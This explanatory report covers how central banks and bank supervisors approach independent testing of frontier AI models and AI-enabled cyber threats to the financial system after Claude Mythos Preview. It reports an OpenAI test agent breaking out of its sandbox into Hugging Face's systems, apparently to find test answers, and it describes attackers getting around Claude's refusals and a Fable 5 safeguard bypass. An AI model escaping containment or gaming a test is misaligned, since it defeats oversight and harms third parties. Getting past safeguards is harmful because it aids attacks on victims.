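# Independent testing of AI models as a response by central banks and bank supervisors to AI-enabled cyber threats

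## What central banks and supervisors mean by testing an AI model

Independent testing of an AI model means examining what the model can do, or whether its safeguards hold, without leaving the design, conduct or reporting of the test to the company that built it. Central banks and bank supervisors became interested in such tests in the spring of 2026 because of the hacking abilities of new frontier models, which were among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. On 7 April, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking ability. Banks run on software, much of it shared, so central banks and supervisors needed to know how dangerous these models were and whose assessments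 to trust.

Central banks and supervisors use the word "testing" for several different activities, most of which do not involve examining an AI model. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank in Basel, lists what financial authorities in eleven jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, did after Mythos. Nearly all of the measures concern what banks should do, such as patching faster, rehearsing recovery and briefing their boards. The Bank of England is the only authority listed as calling for the models themselves to be tested before release. This is partly because these authorities have the legal power to give orders to banks but mostly not to AI companies.

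### Who can give orders to whom

A central bank issues a country's money, runs the system through which banks settle payments with one another, and monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. A prudential supervisor checks that individual banks and insurers operate safely. In Britain, the Bank of England does both jobs, supervising firms through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). In Australia and Canada, the supervisor is separate from the central bank.

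Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, argued in *Growth and regulation* (2026) that the main reason for regulating banks is to protect deposits, which make up most of the money people hold. Banks lend out much of that money, so the system depends on confidence, and a bank that cannot make payments for a week hurts far more people than just its shareholders. Supervisors can therefore demand documents, send in inspectors, order a bank to fix problems and, as a last resort, restrict what it may do or take away its licence.

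Their powers over the companies that banks buy from are newer and narrower. In July 2026 the UK government, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, named the cloud computing units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The regulators can now gather information from these firms, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, but only for the systemic services they provide to finance. Google also builds frontier models, but the regime covers them only where they form part of such a service. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), an MP asked whether the Bank had the staff and know-how to hold these companies' systems to account, and Nathanaël Benjamin, an executive director at the Bank, replied that the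 PRA has whole divisions of specialists in operational resilience. Operational resilience is the ability to keep vital services running through a disruption, which is a different expertise from knowing what a language model can do.

The EU has a similar arrangement under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that EU regulators had designated 19 technology companies that they can supervise directly. The regulators will assess whether each supplier has suitable risk management and governance to keep its services resilient, according to CNMV (2025), Spain's securities regulator. This is quite different from testing how well a supplier's newest model writes attack code.

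A bank supervisor usually has no power over an AI developer. To change this, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was among the first four companies designated. Supervisors can also reach developers indirectly, through banks' contracts. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains that DORA requires European banks to secure audit and inspection rights from their technology suppliers, and that a supplier supporting a "critical or important function" must take part in simulated attacks on the bank. A developer that sells to European banks can therefore be bound by its contracts with them. No such contract exists if a developer's model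 reaches the financial system only because attackers use it.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey also chairs, has the widest view but the weakest powers. It brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international bodies, but its decisions do not legally bind them. *About the FSB* describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure". Bailey could therefore only ask for action when he told the G20's finance ministers, in an August 2026 letter quoted by The National (2026), that many jurisdictions lacked protocols for managing the release of frontier models.

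### From a flaw in shared software to a stolen payment password

An invented case shows how four terms used below fit together. Suppose two hundred banks use the same program to exchange payment files with their business customers. The program does not check how long a file name is, so anyone who sends a long enough name can make the server run commands hidden in it. This missing check is a *vulnerability*, which Crisanto and colleagues define as a weakness in an IT system that an attacker can use. While neither the program's maker nor the public knows about it, it is called a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

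After finding the flaw, the attacker must still construct a file name that makes the server run the attacker's commands instead of crashing. This working piece of code is called an *exploit*. The attacker uses it to get into one bank's server and finds a stored password that staff use to release outgoing payments. The attacker then logs in with that password and sends money without any further hacking, and the activity looks like an employee's in the payment system.

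Once the maker learns of the flaw, it writes a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the weakness. The patch protects only the banks that install it. Banks have reason to delay, because software upgrades carry their own risk. Benjamin told the Treasury Committee that an upgrade may break something even when no attacker is involved. But delay is also risky, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the maker fixed, then attack banks that have not installed the patch. Installing it also doesn't undo the theft of a password, so the bank still has to notice the theft and change the password.

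### Four activities with one name

Bailey wrote in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank makes banks prove their resilience "through stress tests and penetration testing". He also called for international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment. These three kinds of test examine different things and are run by different people. Banks also carry out a fourth kind, on the models they use in their own business.

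A *model test* examines the AI itself. Developers test their own products, and university researchers and government bodies also run model tests. One such body is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which belongs to the science ministry. Some tests measure capability by giving the model hacking tasks and seeing how far it gets. Others test the safeguards by trying to get the model to give help it should refuse. A bad result gives the developer a reason to hold the model back or strengthen its protections. Whether anyone can force the developer to do so depends on the country and the laws available. Crisanto and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US government became concerned about a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, and issued an export control directive that led the company to cut off foreign users. The government lifted the control on 1 July,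 after Anthropic had added a safeguard against that particular bypass. In this case a model test led to government action, but the government acted under export law, and no bank supervisor has a comparable power.

A *bank test* examines a bank's defences, whatever tools the attacker uses. The most demanding version is the threat-led penetration test, in which skilled testers attack a bank's live systems with its permission, using the methods of real criminals. DORA requires regular tests of this kind, according to The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA*. The test gives the bank a list of weaknesses to fix, and its supervisor can check that it fixed them. The result may reveal very little about AI. If the testers got in by guessing a password, for example, they found a weakness that would have existed before Mythos.

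Central banks also run *stress tests and crisis exercises*, in which many institutions work through the same imagined disaster. Business Quarter reported in *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) that the Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, and that it is preparing a separate exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. The Bank tests the institutions, and AI is part of the scenario, so the headline is a little misleading. Poor results can lead to higher standards for all institutions. In July, Bailey (2026) wrote in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, addressed to the Treasury Committee's chair, that the Bank was already considering whether banks' present ability to recover is good enough. Options he mentioned include a "bare metal rebuild", which means restoring a system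 from nothing in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that would deliver a minimum level of service.

A central bank that says it is testing AI may be studying risks other than hacking. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank wanted to know whether AI trading agents would behave as a herd and deepen a sell-off in a market already under stress.

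In *model validation*, finally, a bank checks the models it relies on. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, people who did not build that model should check its predictions against the loans that went bad, and keep checking as borrowers and the economy change. If the model does badly, the bank corrects it, limits its use or drops it, and the supervisor can press for any of these. The underlying worry is what the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors, calls "model risk", the possibility that a poorly trained or governed model will behave unpredictably or get worse over time. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that banks' own use of AI matters as much as the cyber threat from frontier models, and that the two need to be kept separate. A bank whose credit model works well can still lose its payment server to an attacker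 using a different AI model.

### What makes a test independent

A tester can be independent in some respects but not others. One is the choice of tasks, which can strongly affect the result. ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises built from real vulnerabilities, gives an AI evidence that a particular flaw exists and requires it to produce a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, only 15 times. But Opus 4.6 could already *find* zero-days in complex software, as Crisanto and colleagues point out. A tester who set only finding tasks might well have reported a much smaller improvement, so a developer that chooses the tasks can, knowingly or not, determine how large the improvement appears.

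The tester's level of access matters as much. Testing through the public interface alone examines the model and its safeguards together, which shows what an ordinary customer can do with the model but is a poor guide to what happens once somebody gets past the safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5, which only selected organisations received, has some of the safeguards lifted. Access can also include internal documents, such as records of the developer's own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym internally, with safeguards off and an unreleased model among those under test. The AI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in search of the test's answers. OpenAI disclosed this, but an outsider with only the public version would have had little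 chance of discovering it.

Testing a model also costs money. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate that a complete attack using Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000, and a serious test needs many attempts because a model may succeed on one and fail on the next. A developer can make the test affordable by offering the computing time for free, but the tester then accepts support from the company whose model it is testing.

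The right to publish is harder to judge, because some secrecy is justified. Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so a full account would have shown criminals which flaws they could exploit. Supervisors also keep some information secret, and Bailey told Hillier that he could describe banks' preparedness only in aggregate. A test would be compromised if the developer could suppress conclusions it disliked, rather than only details that would help an attacker.

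The last element is the power to act on the result. In Britain, AISI tests models and the PRA gives orders to banks, but neither can order a developer to keep a model off the market.

AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows that a test can be only partly independent of the model's developer. AISI tried the model out in cyber ranges it had built itself, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, so Anthropic did not set the tasks. But Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, so AISI depended on the company for access to the model it was testing.

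The authorities and their researchers repeatedly give four reasons for wanting independent tests. First, developers have products to sell, so they may understate a danger or, as critics accused Anthropic of doing with Mythos, exaggerate it. Second, access is unequal. Goldman Sachs was already using Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*, while British banks still lacked it in late May, according to Reuters. Third, supervisors who set deadlines for banks need to know how much time there is. AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only about four to seven months behind the closed ones. Fourth, the risks cross borders more easily than a supervisor's powers do. This is a particular worry in the EU, where the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier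 AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) counted only one leading AI provider to the financial sector headquartered in the bloc.

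## How AI-enabled cyber attacks could threaten the whole financial system

A cyber attack threatens financial stability when it stops so many firms, or one firm that so many others depend on, that people and businesses can no longer make payments, borrow or access their money. If criminals steal only one bank's payment password, that bank and its customers may lose a lot of money, but other banks can carry on. Three official studies published in 2026 examine how a cyber attack could threaten financial stability and what AI adds to that risk.

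*A Mythos moment* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, combined tests of AI models with figures on software flaws, the cost of attacks and share prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a June note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), traced the routes from attack to crisis in more detail, mostly using other researchers' evidence. In November the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and three co-authors, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the study compared the abilities and prices of AI models and drew on a database of past attacks.

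### From a flaw in shared software to a run on banks

In the earlier hypothetical example, two hundred banks use the same payment-file program. An exploit for its flaw works against every bank that has not installed the patch, so an attacker who can break into one of these unpatched banks can probably break into forty.

Before anyone can exploit a software flaw, somebody has to find it. This used to take scarce experts a lot of time, and few of them examined obscure programs that only banks use. AI reduces the time and expertise needed. Adrian and colleagues point out that it also extends the search to old or specialised code in programming languages that few human attackers can read, which banks have a lot of. Aldasoro and colleagues looked for signs of faster discovery in the US National Vulnerability Database, where publicly reported flaws get a severity score out of ten. Flaws that score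 nine or more are typically easy to exploit and very damaging. About seven of these appeared per day in 2018–21, ten per day in 2022–25, and almost twenty per day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks, and the count also grows with the size of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. It also excludes flaws that criminals have found and kept secret.

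The attacker then has to use the flaw before the banks close it. Adrian and colleagues reproduce a series from the website Zerodayclock.com that measures the time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first confirmed attack using it. The average has fallen markedly since 2018, and in a growing share of cases the attack came on or before the day of disclosure. The series includes only flaws that attackers went on to use. If it groups them by year of disclosure, the recent averages will also be too short, because any first attack that comes two years after a 2026 disclosure is not yet in the data. But the EU's cybersecurity agency has also concluded that AI is shortening the time to exploitation, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

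AI also changes the price of an attack. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, assuming that it uses about 100 million tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) at current prices. Other frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, would cost about a fifth as much, and cheaper ones such as DeepSeek could cost as little as $50 to $100. These prices are per attempt, so a $75 attempt that works one time in a hundred is as expensive per break-in as a $7,500 attempt that always works. Still, $10,000 would buy at least a hundred of the cheapest attempts, perhaps at a hundred different banks, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm if nobody notices it.

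An attacker who gets into a bank's systems may quietly copy data, which hurts customers but leaves the bank running. The financial system is in danger when services stop, either because the attacker has locked or altered the bank's records or because the bank has shut down its own systems to investigate. Adrian and colleagues distinguish two ways several banks can lose services at once. In the first, each bank runs its own copy of the same flawed program and has to repair it. In the second, the banks all rely on one outside supplier that the attacker hits, and they can only wait or switch to a substitute, if they have one. AI particularly increases the likelihood of the first, because a human team can work on only a few break-ins at a time, whereas someone running many AI agents can try the same flaw at many banks in the same week.

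Missed payments then harm banks that nobody attacked. Suppose Bank A starts the day with £200 million in its account at the central bank. It has to pay out £900 million and expects £850 million to come in. This is normal, because banks fund much of what they send with what they receive. Attackers then shut down Bank B, which fails to send £300 million of the money Bank A was expecting. Bank A can now pay out at most £750 million, so it is £150 million short, although it is solvent and its computers work. If it delays its own payments, the banks waiting for them run short too. Other banks may still be sending money to Bank B, where it piles up unused.

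A central bank can lend Bank A the missing £150 million against good collateral, which may be enough for one afternoon, but it cannot tell Bank B which payments Bank B had already made when its records were corrupted. Adrian and colleagues give two examples of operational problems spreading to core markets: the outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a fault in the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023. Neither was a cyber attack or became a crisis. The operators were dealing with a malfunction and did not have to worry about an intruder who might still be inside the system and might strike again as soon as they restarted it.

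Finally, an attack could spread by damaging confidence in banks. A customer who cannot log in does not know whether the bank has a technical problem or has run out of money. Customers of other banks may know only that their bank uses the same supplier, and may reasonably move some money as a precaution. Even a healthy bank cannot pay everyone at once. Adrian and colleagues worry that convincing fake videos, impersonations and invented market news would worsen the loss of confidence during a period of stress. This is plausible, but they give no example of it happening.

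AI therefore seems to change the early steps much more than the later ones. Payment chains and bank runs work as they did before, but banks, their suppliers and the central bank may have to deal with many break-ins at once, with less warning.

### Twenty separate risks and one shared risk

Supervisors worry about shared software and suppliers because they can cause outages at many banks at once, which would be very rare if each bank's outages were independent. Suppose twenty banks each have a 1% chance of a severe outage in any year, and an outage at one bank doesn't change the chance of an outage at another. Under the binomial distribution, the chance that five or more banks have outages in the same year is about 1.4 in a million, or about once in 730,000 years.

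Now suppose that ten of the banks run their payments through one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and that these banks fail whenever the supplier fails and at no other time. Each bank's risk is still 1%, but all ten now fail together once in a hundred years on average, which makes a failure of five or more banks about 7,000 times more likely. A supervisor who looked only at each bank's own chance of failing would see no difference.

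This comparison understates the difference, because it counts independent outages that fall anywhere in the same year, while an outage at the supplier takes down all ten customers at the same moment. If each independent outage lasted a day and was equally likely to fall on any day of the year, the chance of five falling on the same day would be about 18 billion times smaller than the chance of five falling in the same year.

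In this example, AI might make each bank easier to break into, or it might create a small chance that one attacker uses the same flaw against all the banks at once.

| Assumption | Each bank's yearly risk | Chance that five or more of the twenty fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outages | 1% | 1.4 in a million |
| Independent outages, with each bank's risk doubled | 2% | 39 in a million |
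| Independent outages at 1%, plus a 0.1% chance of one attack that stops all twenty | 1.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten banks depend entirely on one supplier with a 1% chance of failure | 1% | about 1 in 100 |

All these numbers are invented, and only the comparison matters. Real banks fall between the extremes, since most have some backup arrangements and few depend on one supplier for everything. In the third row, the chance of a multiple failure rises about 700-fold. I think this is easy to miss when looking at a single bank, because the bank's own risk rises only from 1% to 1.1%, which its board would hardly notice.

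Leaving security to each bank may not be enough. A bank that reports a flaw in shared software protects every other user but gets only a small part of the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that firms may therefore look for and disclose too few flaws, and see this as a reason for authorities to coordinate scanning and information-sharing. Supervisors also need to know which banks depend on the same technology. According to Adrian and colleagues, measurement of these dependencies is still at an early stage, with few standard metrics and uneven coverage across countries.

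### The patching dilemma

Banks can defend themselves by installing patches faster, but a hurried patch can itself stop a bank's payments. How long a bank should test a patch therefore depends on how quickly attackers are likely to strike.

Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage if a bank installs it at once, and a 0.5% chance if the bank tests it for ten days first. Suppose also that on each of those ten days attackers have a 0.05% chance of exploiting the unpatched flaw and causing an equally bad outage. Testing first then carries a total risk of about 1%, so the bank should test. If AI raises the attackers' daily chance to 0.3%, the total risk of testing first rises to about 3.5%, and the bank should install the patch immediately. The two options are equally risky when the daily chance is about 0.15%. No bank knows the daily chance for a particular flaw, which is one reason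 patching decisions are so hard.

An outage caused by a faulty patch is usually easier to undo than one caused by an attack, because a bank can usually remove the patch but cannot take back stolen data. However, if two hundred banks install the same faulty patch on the same evening, they can all go down together without any attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, including some at banks. It was a routine update to security software and did not fix a vulnerability, but a hurried patch could fail in the same way. Installing patches in stages limits this danger but leaves the banks that patch last exposed to attack for longer.

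More flaws also mean more patches. If each carefully tested patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, a bank that installs fifty a year has about a 22% chance of at least one outage. With a hundred patches, this rises to about 39%.

Supervisors have nevertheless favoured speed. The ECB implicitly expects banks to cut the time they take to patch critical systems from weeks to days or hours, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. Smaller banks will struggle with this because they often rely on outside firms for the technical work. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, argues that banks should patch outside their usual maintenance windows and that, in return, authorities and customers should tolerate more planned downtime and see it as responsible practice instead of failure.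 This seems right to me, because demanding patches within hours conflicts with penalising every interruption.

Adrian and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in poorer countries. Banks there use the same global software but have fewer people to patch it. They also rely more on small vendors for custom-built applications, which can slow fixes. However, AI may be less effective against systems built for a single bank.

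Some shared components cannot be replaced within days. Banks protect payments and passwords with a small number of encryption methods, and replacing one means changing every system that uses it, including systems at the firms they connect to. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) warned that AI and quantum computing could speed up the development of tools that break the security of information systems, and that existing strategies would need at least a partial rethink. The practical questions for a bank are how long a replacement would take and whether it has a list of where it uses each method.

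### What attackers have done with AI so far

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. Crisanto and colleagues describe the case, based on an investigation by the security company Gambit Security. The attacker relied on two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both available before Mythos. They sifted data from hundreds of servers, picked out valuable targets and tailored exploits in hours instead of days or weeks. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker found ways around this. The stolen data related to up to 195 million people. That is more than Mexico's population, so the figure presumably includes duplicates or people who have died.

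The Mexican case shows that one person can now do work that used to need a team. It is weaker evidence of how AI would fare against a well-defended bank, because the attacker got into several of the agencies manually, and ordinary measures such as patching and changing passwords could have fixed many of the weaknesses.

South Korean banks began to disclose attacks in late September 2026. Shinhan Bank lost personal information on about 25,000 customers and KB Kookmin Bank on 119, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). CrowdStrike investigated the campaign. Its 7 October report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), says it found servers used to attack the country's financial institutions and steal their data. The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool made in China that automates penetration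 testing. ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to outside ones such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

CrowdStrike also recovered records of the attacker's AI sessions. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on attackers, described the person as relatively unskilled. When Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, asked what the AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." This included finding weak points in websites and carrying out SQL injection, a decades-old technique in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text, and the database runs them. Several of the institutions had left security holes in systems used by employees or loan brokers, and the attacker got in through these without needing to breach the core banking platform.

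The attacker's identity is less certain. In one session the user asked Claude to write a CV, and the details pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. But CrowdStrike could not confirm that this person was behind the breaches (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). The company assessed with only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. By 22 October, Korean regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, affecting about 100,000 people, though more than one attacker may have been responsible.

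The reported harm in Korea was stolen personal data, so this was not a financial stability event. It does undermine the assumption of independence in the arithmetic above. AI gave one person the time to attack many banks, so the banks had trouble in the same few weeks without needing to share software or a supplier.

An attack in Brussels in November 2026 came closer to the kind of harm that matters for payments, which is the disruption of services. Arghire (2026) reported in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* that the Commission had confirmed the disruption and the use of AI in the attack. The Commission had no evidence of stolen data, but it had taken some services offline itself to contain the attack. It would be sensible for a bank to do the same, but its customers would be unable to pay while those services were offline.

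### What the breach statistics can show

The most quoted figures on AI-enabled attacks come from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against them. It counted 89% more activity by AI-enabled attackers in 2025 than in 2024. The count depends on CrowdStrike being able to tell when an attacker is using AI, so some of the rise may come from better detection. CrowdStrike also found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network, a measure it calls "breakout time". That gives a bank little time to notice an intruder and decide what to shut down. The official papers disagree about how much breakout time has changed. Crisanto and colleagues call it a 65% increase in speed, which would put the earlier figure at about 48 minutes, while Adrian and colleagues call it a 65% reduction in time, which would make it about 83.

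Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes a broader count of breaches, using cases from police forces, investigators, law firms and insurers. Crisanto and colleagues cite its 2026 finding that attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, against 13% for stolen or misused login details. It was the first time that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in. Organisations also fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency had marked as critical, down from 38% the year before. These figures are consistent with faster exploitation and slower patching, but they do not show that AI was the cause. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that breach data in general contain more information about the type of incident than about the tools, partly because attackers do not report what they used.

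An AI developer can directly observe how attackers use its own tools. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted 13,873 actions by stage of attack. Crisanto and colleagues report that the accounts had used AI at every stage, most often to disable or evade security controls. Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the second. This is useful evidence that less skilled people are attempting more serious attacks, but it covers only people Anthropic caught and relies on Anthropic's own risk ratings.

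The ECB study used data retrieved from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents on 10 November 2026. The repository records publicly reported attacks that have a political side or involve critical infrastructure. It leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money, which are a major concern for banks. It also broadened its rules for inclusion in February 2023, which may explain part of the rise after that date. EconoTimes reports that the study states these limits.

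### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Crisanto and colleagues summarise the sceptics' argument that, even if the new models are good at hacking, finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of an attack. The attacker still has to choose a worthwhile target, stay inside the system and avoid detection. Sceptics also argue that AI mainly speeds up existing methods, and that most breaches still begin with weak logins or known flaws that nobody has patched. Some large financial institutions therefore believe they can handle frontier AI within their existing risk management. On this view, banks should strengthen their passwords and patching before focusing on Mythos.

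The sceptics can cite both main cases above. Better basic security would have stopped much of what happened in Mexico, and Meyers said the Korean attack succeeded because the affected systems were poorly secured. CrowdStrike's data also support the sceptics. Adrian and colleagues note that in the vast majority of the attacks CrowdStrike detected, the intruders used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes and trusted systems.

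I think the sceptics are right about what banks should do first, but that doesn't mean the danger is small. If attackers mainly get in through known flaws, a tool that exploits those flaws faster and at more banks increases the danger, even if it never finds a new one. Many banks also haven't done the basics. The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of the lenders it supervises and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*).

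A more optimistic argument is that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Defenders can search their own source code openly, with help from the people who wrote it, and attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders fix before release. The number of security bugs fixed each month in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. AI also helps after a break-in. When an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company spotted the break-in with the help of AI. It then used AI to work through over 17,000 events within hours, a job that would otherwise have taken days. Adrian and colleagues also list spotting payment fraud and deciding which systems to restore first as uses for AI.

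Aldasoro and colleagues argue that AI may favour attackers even if both sides adopt it at the same pace, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. But this was equally true before AI, and banks mostly coped, so it doesn't explain why AI would help attackers more than before. The most plausible reason is the delay between finding a flaw and removing it everywhere. AI speeds up the finding for both sides, but the defender still has to write the patch, test it and get thousands of organisations to install it, and an attacker can skip all of this. The ECB study adds that defenders pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they may use them, and decide more slowly because they are regulated. Attackers can often make do with cheap models.

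Attackers' advantage might not last. Software contains a limited number of serious flaws at any one time, and if AI removes them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually find less to exploit. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace of fixes will stay high or fall again as the bugs run out. The claim in the ECB study also covers only the near term. Share prices do not show whether the advantage will last. Shares in cyber security companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos, although a more dangerous world should increase demand for their products. Many observers concluded that investors expected those products to become obsolete, but investors may also have expected AI to strengthen banks' and other firms' own defences.

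None of the attacks described above stopped a country's payments or caused a run on a bank. Sceptics also point to this, and it is evidence against the claim that a crisis was imminent in the spring, but it is weak evidence about rare events. Even if the chance of an AI-enabled financial crisis were an alarming 10% a year, there would still be a 93% chance of seeing none in the eight months after April 2026. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Bank of England and the ECB were already pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because they feared that serious disruption could come sooner than they had thought.

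Much of the disagreement is about how long a head start defenders will have. If they get the best models well before attackers do, they can use that time to find and fix the worst flaws. The ECB study found that Chinese models, many of which anyone can download and modify, matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests just four months after its release, but that only the most advanced models did well on harder tests. An easy test stops being informative once several models do well on it. Adrian and colleagues cite Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises on which Mythos scored 100%, and warn that supervisors who rely on such scores or on developers' own assurances may underestimate what the models can do. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that operators of important financial infrastructure could take part in testing new models before release. They would then know sooner which flaws to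 fix first and roughly how long they had to fix them.

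## Claude Mythos Preview: which authorities and banks could test it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It describes three examples that already had patches. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to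 go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. When a patch is ready, the company can release the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the document hasn't changed since April. Until then, outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw is.

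Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The eleven launch partners were JPMorgan Chase, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named, and it named no central bank or bank supervisor. Bank of America had also taken part from the start, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026).

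Anthropic restricted the model mainly because the same skill serves attackers and defenders, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous uses. It wanted the makers of important software to fix its worst flaws before similar models became common. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without protections.

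Critics suspected that the warnings were also marketing. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic used the words "risk", "safeguard" and "vulnerability" 336, 121 and 128 times in 2026, against 30, 33 and 10 times for OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because a company would also use these words more often if its product were more dangerous or if it published more. The prices are better evidence, because they show that some of the organisations hearing the warnings were also future customers. After the free credits run out, Glasswing members pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it produces.

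But Anthropic's warning could help to sell the model and still be true. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company in the programme, reportedly found about 2,000 bugs with the model, including around 400 of high or critical severity. These cases make it hard to dismiss the announcement as hype, but they don't show how much better Mythos Preview was than models already on sale.

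### The reaction in April

American officials acted first. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), convened a meeting hosted by the Treasury in Washington. The meeting was meant to make sure that the largest banks knew about the risks and were defending their systems. RTÉ reported that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended.

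A week later Bailey told an audience in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He said the key issue was how far the model could identify vulnerabilities in other systems that attackers could then exploit. Neither he nor most of his European colleagues could check this themselves.

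This became clear at that week's spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Washington. Officials had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, called Anthropic a responsible company but said that no governance framework existed for such models. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, said his agency was still considering the right response. Some European regulators and executives complained that they lacked information, since most could not test the model. An executive at a large European bank said the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but it was too early to know.

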